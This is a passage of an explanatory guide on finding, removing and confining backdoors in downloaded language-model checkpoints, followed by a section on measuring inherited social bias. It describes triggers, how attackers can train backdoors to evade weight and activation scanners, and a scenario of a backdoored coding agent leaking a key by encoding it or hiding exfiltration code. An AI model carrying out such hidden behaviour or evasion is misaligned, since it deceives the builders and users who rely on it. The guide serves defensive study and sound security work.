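Some backdoored models memorize their poisoned examples less strongly. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoored model they trained. If a model rarely writes out its poisoned examples, step 2 has little recurring text to analyze, and the scanner may miss the trigger. They also report that their method, which compares internal activations, can strengthen the evidence, so the two methods could be used together.

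### Scanning through text alone

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes "self-feeding" for builders who can only send prompts to a model and read its answers. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, uses the answer as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times. The answers tend to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and may include a trigger.

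They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Self-feeding exposed backdoors in five of the six, while repeating the same prompt worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. About 19% of the self-feeding chains succeeded. If every chain had that chance independently, 20 chains would find a backdoor with probability

1 − (1 − 0.192)²⁰ ≈ 98.6%.

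Twenty attempts failed to expose the backdoor in one model, so the chance of detection depends on the model, and more prompts may not help. The method also requires recognizing malicious output. That was easy here because the backdoors produced explicit malicious strings, but insecure code that looks normal would be harder to spot.

Detection rates from one set of models may not hold for another. BAIT, a scanner that reconstructs the attacker's intended output, had an average AUC of 0.98 in its own paper, according to Hasan and Hossain. (AUC measures how well a score separates backdoored models from clean ones, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.) When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own poisoned models, its detection rate was between 43% and 92%, depending on the model family. ICLScan's detection rate was 0% to 67%, despite near-perfect reported results and even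 though the team supplied the reply to look for. Microsoft had an interest in its own scanner winning this comparison. Still, the drop is a good reason to treat the 87.8% for Microsoft's scanner with caution too, until someone else tests it on other backdoors.

### Reading the weights

If someone planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a known model, the change in weights, Δ, should contain traces of it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger there without running the suspect model at all. For a weight matrix W and a token k, the method computes

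s(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖,

where x_k is the token's internal representation at that layer, measured in the trusted parent. A large value means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to that token.

On its own this is nearly useless, because all fine-tunes of one base model tend to change the response to the same tokens. The values from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its values in a handful of clean fine-tunes:

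z(k) = (s(k) − clean mean) / clean standard deviation.

The method takes each token's highest z across several early layers and reports the top-scoring word. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

Khilar also reports that an attacker who knows the formula can evade the method by training the model to keep the trigger's score down. When Khilar tried this on two backdoors, the method no longer identified either trigger, while both backdoors still worked every time and accuracy on clean prompts did not change. The method also flagged two of six clean models because their learning rate differed from that of the reference models, but rescaling the weight changes fixed this.

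The largest model in these tests had 0.5 billion parameters, so the method is unproven on models of the size most builders use. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter models.

### Comparing a fine-tune with its declared parent

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several ways of comparing a suspect model with its parent, using backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer most. It then estimates how the remaining layers would carry each direction to the output, and lists the words that direction would make more likely. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of these lists.

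This method put a word that named the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The score is described as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, because the team knew which word to look for. A builder would have to read the lists and judge which words were suspicious.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method for finding triggers ranked the trigger as high in these controls as in the backdoored models. A high rank may show only that the phrase was in the training data, so the builder still has to check whether it changes the model's behaviour. Every method failed on some backdoor or against some attempt to hide one. Comparing weights worked against one kind of evasion, and comparing outputs or activations worked against another, but no method worked against both.

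All these comparisons share a basic limit, which follows from the sum

(base weights + Δ) − base weights = Δ.

If the backdoor was already in the parent, the subtraction hides it. The comparison is useful for checking a stranger's fine-tune of a well-known model, but it can't show that the well-known model itself is free of backdoors. It also requires identifying the right parent.

Adapters are easier to examine because the file already contains the change in weights. In *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured how strongly LoRA adapters for an image generator responded to every token in its vocabulary. They tested 840 backdoored adapters and 840 popular public ones that they treated as clean. The scan flagged 96.6% of the backdoored adapters and 11% of the others, and took a few seconds per adapter after loading. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 5%, but also reduced detection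 of backdoored adapters to 84%.

### Comparing internal activations

A model's activations are the internal values it computes while processing an input. Haselhorst and colleagues use them to look for unusual behaviour without knowing the trigger or the attacker's goal. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but, if none of the prompts touches the trigger, not the backdoor. They then give both models a wide range of test prompts and add up the differences between their activations over all layers:

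difference(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖.

One of their backdoored models quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The team sorted its test prompts into 518 groups by subject, and the Harry Potter group produced the largest difference. That would have been a good clue to the backdoor, even though none of the group's prompts expressed the obsession that triggered it.

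The method ranked relevant groups better than chance in all eight backdoored models. When the team trained the Harry Potter model to evade detection, the strongest setting lowered the relevant group's rank to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. This result is encouraging, though it comes from a single backdoor.

A builder may get worse results in practice than the team did. The team deliberately included a few test groups close to the triggers, and all the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related subjects, so ordinary prompts would be unlikely to lead a tester to it. The method was also weak on political censorship in DeepSeek-7B, where no relevant group reached the top ten. Even a clean model's ranking has a top ten, so someone has to investigate the prompts before drawing any conclusion.

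Backdoors are much easier to detect from activations when the trigger is already known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports internal features that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers had planted the triggers themselves. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the resulting behaviour.

### What each method needs

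| Method | Required access | Computing time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized-text scan (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | 510 generated texts, then scoring; no training | 36 of 41 found; no alarms on 13 clean models |
| Self-feeding (Hasan and Hossain) | Text access only | Up to 200 prompts per model | Five of six models found |
| Token scores from weights (Khilar) | Weights, a clean parent and about five clean fine-tunes | Under 15 minutes on one graphics processor to prepare the parent, plus training any missing fine-tunes | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors |
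| Parent comparison (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights and a clean parent | One round of preparation for each parent | Relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings |
| Adapter scan (Liu and Zhang) | Adapter, its base model and clean reference adapters | Seconds per adapter | 96.6% found; 11% false alarms |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights and a clean public model, not necessarily the parent | One short fine-tuning run per suspect | Better than chance on all eight backdoored models |

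Microsoft's method is the most practical of these for someone with a single downloaded language model and no trusted parent model. Self-feeding takes little enough compute that it can be added in any case.

### What an alarm or a clean scan means

How much a builder should worry about an alarm depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. It also depends on the false-alarm rate, which is uncertain because the test included only 13 clean models. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no alarms among 13 clean models is (1 − f)¹³. This falls to 5% when f is 20.6%, so seeing no alarms rules out only rates above 20.6% with 95% confidence.

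Now imagine scanning 100,000 checkpoints with Microsoft's scanner. Of the 100 backdoored ones, it flags about 88. Of the 99,900 clean ones, it could flag as many as 20,580. The chance that a flagged checkpoint really has a backdoor is then

88 / (88 + 20,580) ≈ 0.4%.

This figure is pessimistic, since the true false-alarm rate may be much lower. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 47%, but showing that the rate is that low would require scanning about 3,000 clean models without a single alarm. Liu and Zhang tested a large clean set, and their false-alarm rate gives a chance of about 0.9% under the same 1-in-1,000 assumption.

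Microsoft's scanner reports the candidate string along with the alarm, so a builder can test it. If adding the string makes the model answer every question with the same threat, something is almost certainly wrong. The phrase about a biology doctor that nearly caused a false alarm would look much less suspicious when tested this way. Checking a candidate takes a few minutes, so someone scanning one model can tolerate even a fairly high false-alarm rate, but the same rate would be a serious problem for a site scanning a million models.

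A clean scan is also informative. The scanner misses about 12 of the 100 backdoored checkpoints and passes at least 79,320 of the clean ones, so the remaining risk is at most about

12 / (12 + 79,320) ≈ 0.015%,

down from 0.1%. This reduction applies only to backdoors like those in the test, with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply. For a backdoor that responds to a topic or to the length of the prompt, the risk may be almost unchanged.

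The starting risk matters too. If a checkpoint comes from an unknown account and the builder estimates a 5% chance of a backdoor, an alarm raises that estimate to at least 18% and a clean scan lowers it to about 0.8%. Scanning is therefore most worthwhile when the checkpoint's provenance is poor.

Even a perfect scan of a model's weights wouldn't rule out hidden instructions in an agent built on it. Matsuoka points out that these can also sit in the agent's stored memory, its plugins or the documents it retrieves, and can take effect even if the model is clean.

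### The proof that undetectable backdoors can exist

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In one of their constructions, the backdoor activates only on inputs that carry a valid digital signature. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find such an input, which is computationally infeasible if the signature scheme is secure.

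A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights. According to Khilar's summary, the proof that it works covers certain two-layer networks with random features and assumes that two mathematical problems are hard to solve. Later work extended the result to pretrained image networks. Another proof shows that, in a class of deep networks, even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor.

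So no scanner can guarantee to find every backdoor. The theorem doesn't show that any public checkpoint contains an undetectable one, or that the backdoors attackers plant in practice are hard to find. The proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights in a special way, while most of the backdoors in the experiments above came from training on poisoned examples. Khilar cites an argument that if ordinary training can teach a model to recognize a trigger, then the rule for recognizing it must be learnable, and someone with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. The loose triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues found are consistent with this, since a backdoor that checks signatures wouldn't respond to an approximate trigger.

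The argument is less reassuring when the publisher controls the whole training process and could, in principle, use a cryptographic construction to hide a backdoor. A clean scan is little evidence against such a backdoor, so the builder has to rely on trusting the publisher and limiting what the model can do.

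## Remove a suspected backdoor or limit what it can do

When a backdoor detector flags a checkpoint or the checkpoint fails a provenance check, the builder can discard it, try to clean it, or run it where a backdoor could do little harm.

Discarding the suspected checkpoint usually takes the least work if a suitable replacement exists, because the builder can repeat the fine-tuning on a different base model with the same data. *Patronus* (2025), which describes a cleaning method for pretrained language models, argues that anyone with enough computing power to fine-tune a model can also run the method, which took three passes over the data. But the same computing time could be used to fine-tune a base model that nobody suspects. The replacement should not be derived from the suspected base model, since other fine-tuned versions of that model may contain the same backdoor.

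Some provenance failures can be handled more simply. If a hash doesn't match, downloading the model again from the developer may solve the problem. Help Net Security reports that joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA is to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk.

Cleaning a model makes sense when the builder has some idea of what the backdoor does and has no good substitute for the model, as can happen with a small language that few models handle well. Limiting what a model can do is worthwhile for any model that can act on a computer, whether or not it has been cleaned.

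### Pruning idle units

In some backdoored networks, certain units respond to the trigger but are almost inactive on clean data. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes a defence that runs clean examples through the network, records each unit's average activation, and removes the least active units first until accuracy falls by a set amount. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. In a network that recognized spoken digits, pruning cut attack success from 77% to 13% and lowered accuracy by about 4%. Fine-tuning the pruned network on clean data reduced attack success to 2%, with accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.0% originally.

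The same paper showed that an attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor use the same units as normal processing. Pruning alone then gave the same protection only when it reduced the digit network's accuracy by 55%. Fine-tuning after pruning still removed this backdoor, because clean data now activated the units that carried it.

Later attacks have been harder to prune away. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024), pruning half the channels of a ResNet-18 left attack success at 89.59% but lowered accuracy from 88.33% to 76.73%. *CatBack* (2025) tested pruning up to 90% of the feed-forward units in two models for tabular data and then fine-tuning. This removed the backdoor from one model on small two-class datasets, but not on large datasets.

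Pruning works better on language models when it targets the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* tested five models with backdoors that made them comply with dangerous requests. A general pruning method reduced average attack success from 65% to 30% and noticeably damaged some models. The paper's method searches for strings that make the model comply, then weakens the roughly 0.1% of units that respond unusually to them. This reduced average attack success to 3%, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need to know that the backdoor makes the model comply with dangerous requests, because the search looks for that effect.

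### Resetting layers or training a new model

Another approach is to replace some layers' weights with random numbers and retrain those layers. This erases whatever the layers stored, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but it doesn't affect a backdoor elsewhere in the network. In the ResNet-18 experiments from *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, attack success stayed high until the reset reached the last four convolutional layers. By then accuracy had fallen from 88.33% to 79.49%. The attack gives triggered pictures nearly the same internal features as pictures of the attacker's chosen class, so new layers trained on those features also learn to assign triggered pictures to that class.

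*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) proposes resetting only the units that seem to carry the backdoor, which should preserve more of the model's abilities than resetting whole layers. Resetting whole layers is a poor choice for a large language model because a few thousand fine-tuning examples can't restore what those layers learned in pretraining.

In distillation, the builder trains a new model, the student, on the suspect model's answers without reusing any of its weights. If none of the builder's prompts sets off the backdoor, the answers contain no direct example of it. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that earlier language-model backdoors did not pass to students, but that an attacker can design one that does. The builder doesn't need to know the trigger, but the student is often smaller than the original model and may lose some ability.

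A builder should also avoid distillation prompts from the supplier of the suspect model, because a student could learn the backdoor from prompts that contain the trigger. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) notes this risk for students distilled on 3,000 prompts, 5% of which contained the trigger. The paper also measures selectivity, the refusal rate with the exact trigger minus the average rate on control prompts. If a student refused 95% of triggered prompts and 90% of controls, its selectivity would be only 5 points, but ordinary users would constantly run into refusals.

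Starting the student from a different base is safest, because Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher's traits can pass to a student through unrelated data when the two share a base. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) instead starts the student from a partly randomized copy of the suspect model. This keeps more of the model's knowledge, but too much randomization destroys normal abilities along with the backdoor. A builder who has a clean base could also fine-tune it directly, so distillation is worthwhile mainly when the suspect model has a skill that the builder's own data can't teach.

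### Training against the harmful behaviour

Latent adversarial training changes a model's internal activations during training. For each prompt, it looks for a small change δ that makes a harmful answer more likely. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives a good answer despite that change:

δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimizes loss(harmful answer | h + δ)

new weights = those that minimize loss(good answer | h + δ*).

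Here h is the model's normal activations and ε limits the size of the change. A trigger also works by changing the activations, so this training may remove its effect even if the trigger never appears in the data.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tried to remove backdoors from five models without using the triggers, though they needed a general idea of the harmful responses. They scored answers with a reward model, where higher scores mean safer answers, instead of counting successful attacks. With the trigger "SpyL4bb", one model's score rose from −6.95 to −1.27 after ordinary preference training, and to 2.78 when they added latent adversarial training. Adding it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point. Another model still scored about 0 with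 the trigger and 3.9 without it, so its backdoor was not completely removed.

BEEAR, a related method that also trains against harmful changes to activations, has had mixed results since. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with several other defences and introduces one that plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors work through similar internal changes, removing the second should weaken the first.

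The table shows attack success in Llama 3.1 8B for backdoors that unlock dangerous answers. The last column gives the lowest answer-quality score, out of 10, across the three triggers.

| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Lowest quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3 |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0 |
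| 4-bit quantization | 83% | 88% | 69% | 4.8 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6 |
| Planting and removing a second backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2 |

BEEAR's best result was on the model with the random-string trigger, but that model also had the lowest quality score and was left almost unusable. The dummy backdoor did much better, but it has to cause the same kind of behaviour as the hidden one. When Iwahana and colleagues used a dummy that made the model insult users, it did not reliably remove a backdoor that unlocked dangerous answers. They also didn't test the defence against an attacker who knew about it.

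Other methods edit the weight change Δ directly. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a method that identifies the few directions in Δ that the backdoor uses. For one direction u of length 1, removing it gives

Δ′ = Δ − u(uᵀΔ).

The paper reports that the method reduced attack success to near zero in every setting tested, preserved normal performance, and required no retraining. Like the scans that examine Δ, the method misses a backdoor that was already in the parent model. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a related weight edit that assumes the defender knows the trigger, so it is most useful after a scanner has recovered the trigger.

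### Why these results can't certify a suspect model

In these experiments, the researchers could add the real trigger after cleaning and count how often the attack still worked. A builder who only suspects a backdoor can't run this test without knowing the trigger, and ordinary tests don't show whether cleaning worked, because the model behaves normally on them before and after.

If a scanner supplies a candidate trigger, it is useful to check that the trigger has stopped working, but the model may have other backdoors, and removing one doesn't necessarily remove the rest. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted several backdoors in each of six language models and removed them one at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Two backdoors that produced a fixed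 sentence still worked almost every time after the team removed backdoors of other kinds.

Results also vary between models. In the pruning comparison, fine-tuning on safety examples cut attack success to about 3% or less on three of the five models, but left it above 50% on both Llama models. The builder can't use a removal method's published success rates to lower the estimated risk, because an attacker may have chosen a backdoor that the method misses. A cleaned model therefore needs the same confinement as an uncleaned one.

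### Confining a model that cannot be cleared

Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated local machine can't send data out by itself, whatever its weights contain. The damage it can do depends on the software around it, which gives it files, tools and credentials. Ordinary security practice can limit each of these:

- Block outbound connections by default and allow only the addresses the task needs. A block of this kind stopped the attempted Qwen upload.
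- Give each tool the narrowest permissions that work, such as access to one repository without the right to delete it. Backups should need a separate account, so that an agent can't destroy both the data and the copy.
- Keep passwords and access keys out of the model's prompts, files and environment. A separate program can hold them and add them to approved requests.
- Have someone review generated code before it runs anywhere with more access than the sandbox.
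- Keep the log from the sandbox tests running, and store it where the agent can't edit it.

The surrounding software has to enforce these rules, because a backdoored model may ignore instructions in the prompt once the trigger appears.

### A coding agent that discloses credentials

Suppose a builder runs a model like ProjectDiscovery's altered Qwen as a coding agent. The project folder contains a key to a cloud database, and a file from an outside contributor contains the trigger. When the agent reads that file, the model tries to disclose the key.

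| Measure | Effect on the key |
|---|---|
| Outbound block | Stops a direct upload, but the key can still leave in a code change that someone later publishes |
| Narrow permissions | Stop the loss if the agent can't read the file with the key; otherwise, a key with few rights does less damage |
| Separate program that holds the key | Stops the loss, as long as the program never returns the key to the agent |
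| Code review | May catch the key in a code change, or code that would send it out later |
| Logs | Don't stop the loss, but can show which key to cancel |

Keeping the key away from the agent is the most reliable of these measures, because the model can't reveal a key it never receives. The agent could still misuse the separate program, for example by using it to delete the database, so the program should accept only the operations the task needs.

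An outbound block with exceptions can still let the key out. For example, an agent that can post to a public code-hosting site can publish the key there. A filter that searches outgoing text for keys may miss one that the model has encoded or split into pieces. The finished program also needs protection, because it may run on a server that has the real key. If the model hides code in the program that reads and sends that key, the key can still leak even if the agent was confined during development, unless a reviewer finds the code or the server blocks the connection.

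### What confinement cannot prevent

Confining a model can't stop harm from the answers users ask it for. A model with no network access can still favour one group of job applicants, give a slightly wrong drug dose or recommend an insecure design.

Review helps only if the reviewer can recognize the mistake. If a reviewer catches each planted flaw with a probability of 90% and the model inserts 20 over a year, the chance that at least one gets through is

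1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%,

assuming that the reviewer's misses are independent.

An attacker may also be a user of the model, as with the backdoor from Zhang and colleagues that extracts a builder's fine-tuning data. Blocking outbound connections doesn't help, because the stolen data leaves in the model's answers. Limiting who can query the model, and how often, reduces the risk, but leaving confidential records out of the fine-tuning data is safer.

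If a wrong answer could do serious harm and nobody can check it independently, the builder should not use a suspect checkpoint for that task, even in a sandbox.

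## Measure and correct inherited social bias

Confinement can't stop a model from favouring one group of job applicants, but this social bias is easier to look for than a backdoor. It needs no secret trigger, so a builder with test examples from each group can measure it directly. Deciding where to correct it is harder. Researchers disagree about how much of a base model's bias reaches the downstream model, partly because they have measured different things.

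### Stereotype scores and error gaps

A stereotype score measures bias in the base model before anyone adapts it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, used a typical one. They took RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and compared the probabilities it gave to sentences such as "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon":

score = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he).

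p_she is the probability of the sentence with "she", and π_she is the probability of the same sentence with the occupation hidden. Dividing by π corrects for a model's tendency to give one pronoun a higher probability regardless of occupation. A score of zero means no association, and a negative score means the model associates the occupation with men.

An error gap measures bias in the finished task by comparing error rates between groups. Suppose a classifier reads biographies and predicts each person's occupation. If it correctly labels 90% of male surgeons but only 70% of female surgeons, the gap in true positive rate is 20 percentage points, and a recruiter who relied on it to find surgeons would miss 30% of the women and 10% of the men. For a filter that removes toxic comments, the more important error is usually the false positive, such as removing a harmless comment because it mentions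 a religion.

A large stereotype score can go with no error gap at all. Suppose that, after the correction, a base model finds "he is a surgeon" four times as likely as "she is a surgeon". The score is log(1/4) ≈ −1.4, a strong association. A builder fine-tunes the model into a classifier that labels a biography "surgeon" when

3 × (evidence of surgery) + 0.5 × (gender signal) − 1

is positive. The gender signal is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and its weight of 0.5 is left over from the base model. A biography that describes operations in detail has evidence of 1, so a man scores 2.5 and a woman 1.5. The classifier labels both as surgeons. If all the surgeons in the test set have biographies like this, the true positive rate is 100% for both groups and the gap is zero.

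If the biography is vaguer and its evidence is 0.4, a man scores 0.7 and a woman −0.3, so the classifier recognizes only the man. The inherited association changes the result only in unclear cases, so a test set of easy examples would miss it.

### Image models that kept a bias

Salman and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for bias transfer because they controlled what the base models learned. In their experiment on old and young faces, they trained one base model on biased data and another on balanced data, then adapted both with the same new pictures.

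| Training pictures | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased base model | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Balanced base model | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| New data, women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| New data, balanced | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The bias survived fine-tuning on women only, which is not very surprising, since those pictures could hardly teach the model anything about men. It also survived fine-tuning on the balanced data. Models adapted from the biased base relied on sex more than models adapted from the balanced one, both with frozen features and with full fine-tuning. The paper shows these results in charts without exact figures, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

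Another experiment used photographs of cats and dogs. In the base model's training data, people appeared with the dogs but not with the cats. The team then adapted the model with 485 pictures of each animal, none of which included people. Adding a person to the picture still strongly affected the model's answer, again under both methods.

The choice of method mattered more for the yellow square that the team had added to pictures of dogs. To counteract the bias, they spread the square evenly across all classes in the new data. Full fine-tuning then removed the bias, but training only a new output layer left some of it, probably because the frozen layers still responded to the square.

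Two further results make it hard to predict how much bias a given base model will pass on. The number of pictures with the square in the original data had no clear effect on how much bias carried over, but the network design did have an effect. Most experiments used ResNet-18, a small image network, and every other design the team tried seemed to resist the planted bias better under full fine-tuning. With frozen features, the bias carried over in all of them.

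### Language models whose errors followed the new data

Steed and colleagues got a very different result with text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and, separately, to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They removed pronouns from the biographies, so the classifier could infer gender only from other clues, such as the word "mother". They then altered the base model in several ways and checked whether the fine-tuned classifier's error gaps changed.

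In the most drastic alteration, the team replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones. The pattern of gaps across the 28 occupations hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two versions, whereas the gaps should have disappeared if pretraining had caused them. For toxic comments, where the team compared false positives for 50 terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", the correlation was 0.64.

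They also tried to debias the base model with a method called SentDebias. It finds the directions v₁, v₂, … along which the model's internal vectors differ most by gender, and subtracts them from each vector h:

h′ = h − γ Σ (h·vⱼ) vⱼ.

Setting γ = 1 completely removes the component of h in those directions. The stereotype scores fell as intended, but the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon when the pronouns were he/him as when they were she/her. Even at γ = 50, the pattern of gaps correlated at 0.96 with the original.

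The base model's stereotype scores correlated with the error gaps across occupations, at 0.43. A regression suggested that this was mostly because the biographies and the pretraining text reflect the same culture. When an occupation's share of she/her biographies was 10% higher, its true positive rate for she/her relative to he/him was 6.5% higher. Reducing the stereotype score by 0.3, about what debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that relative rate.

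Part of the study nevertheless supports bias transfer. When Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned one of the 50 terms from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained classifier kept almost the same pattern of false positives (a correlation of 0.93 with the original), while a classifier that started from random weights did not (0.09). The pretrained model flagged the single word "gay" as toxic, and the team suspects that it learned this from web pages that use the word as an insult. This fits the earlier argument about rare tokens missing from the new data.

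The experiment with random weights shows that the biographies alone were enough to produce the gaps, but it doesn't show that the base model's bias is harmless. When the base model and the new data contain the same stereotype, removing it from only one of them may change very little.

### Prompted models

Prompting changes no weights, so there is more reason to expect bias to carry over. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested this in *Bias after Prompting* with four language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In a sentence like "The carpenter phoned the nurse because he was late", the model has to identify who "he" refers to. In half the sentences, the grammar allows either answer.

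For each of 40 occupations, the team measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They first had the model continue a plain text, then asked it a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples in the prompt. Using the same measure for both avoids a problem in earlier work, which often compared a stereotype score with an unrelated error gap.

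In all four models, the correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94. The team also tested other kinds of bias with questions about people from different groups:

| Kind of bias | Lowest correlation in any model |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.98 |
| Physical appearance | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 |
| Nationality | 0.42 |

These correlations show that the pattern of bias stays the same, but its size can still change. Suppose a model's gaps for four occupations are −40, −10, 20 and 50 points, and a prompt halves them all. The correlation between the old and new gaps is exactly 1, although the model is now half as biased. Llama 3 70B's average gap similarly fell from 22% on plain text to 10% on multiple-choice questions, while Llama 3 8B's fell only from 37% to 28%.

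The prompted Llama 3 8B had an average gap of 49% on sentences with two possible answers, compared with 7% on sentences with one correct answer. As with the vague biography, the inherited association mattered most when the text didn't determine the answer.

Sivakumar and colleagues claim only a correlation, and a high one is expected when the same weights answer nearly the same question in two formats. Their comparison of models before and after instruction tuning is more informative, because that training changes the weights. General instruction tuning did little to correct the models' bias about occupations. Mistral 7B's average gap fell from 41% to 34% and Falcon 40B's from 31% to 29%, while the correlations were 0.99 and 0.98.

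### How the results fit together

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) tested which conditions make an image model inherit bias. They trained one base model to tell men from women, so that it relied heavily on gender, and three others to recognize hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model to recognize 11 other attributes, using 1,024 faces per attribute, and compared the false positive rates for women and men.

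The gender-trained base was no worse than the others for seven of the attributes, but it produced a larger gap for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. More data eventually removed the difference, at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Bags under the eyes are harder to see than earrings and more closely tied to gender in these data, so gender was a more useful shortcut for the model. In a regression over all 11 attributes, both factors increased inheritance.

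These conditions explain much of the disagreement between the studies:

| Study | How the team adapted the model | New training data | What they compared | Inherited bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues (faces) | New output layer or full fine-tuning | 10,000 pictures | Reliance on sex, from biased and balanced bases | Yes, under both methods |
| Wang and Russakovsky | Full fine-tuning | 1,024 pictures in the main comparison | False positive gaps, from gender-trained and other bases | For 4 of 11 attributes |
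| Steed and colleagues | Fine-tuning | About 130,000 comments or over 400,000 biographies | Error gaps, before and after changes to the base | Little, except for words missing from the new data |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Prompting | None | The same choice, before and after prompting | Strong for gender and age, weaker for some other groups |

Prompting alone will probably preserve nearly all of the base model's associations, and training only an output layer will probably preserve many of them. With full fine-tuning, the outcome depends on how much information the new data contain about the groups concerned. A few hundred examples may leave the bias in place, while hundreds of thousands will mostly replace it with whatever bias they contain.

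Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. Freezing can't be the whole explanation, since the bias in the face experiment also remained after full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced pictures. Another possible reason is that the biased base model had already learned to tell old from young, using sex as a shortcut. Fine-tuning on the same task then starts from a model that gets most answers right, and the small remaining error does little to remove the shortcut. The gender-trained base, by contrast, had learned to recognize gender but not to use it for judging earrings. Neither paper tests this explanation.

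Sivakumar and colleagues report that several other language-model studies found a poor correlation between stereotype scores and task errors after fine-tuning, and that one of those studies attributed the field's conflicting results to incompatible measures. A poor correlation could mean that bias doesn't transfer, or that the stereotype score didn't measure the bias relevant to the task. Either way, a stereotype score is a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint, and the error gap on the builder's own task is more useful.

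### Correcting the base model

Developers can try to remove bias before anyone adapts the model. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) divides the methods by whether they change the pretraining data, the training procedure or the pretrained model's output. All produce a base model that a builder still has to fine-tune, so any reduction in bias has to last through that further training.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that it can, at least partly. Hate-speech classifiers often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim" because of one word. To discourage this, the team trained RoBERTa on hate speech with a penalty in the loss:

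loss = classification error + α Σ φ(w)².

Here φ(w) is how much the prediction changes when the group word w is removed from the sentence, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the model normally on a different dataset.

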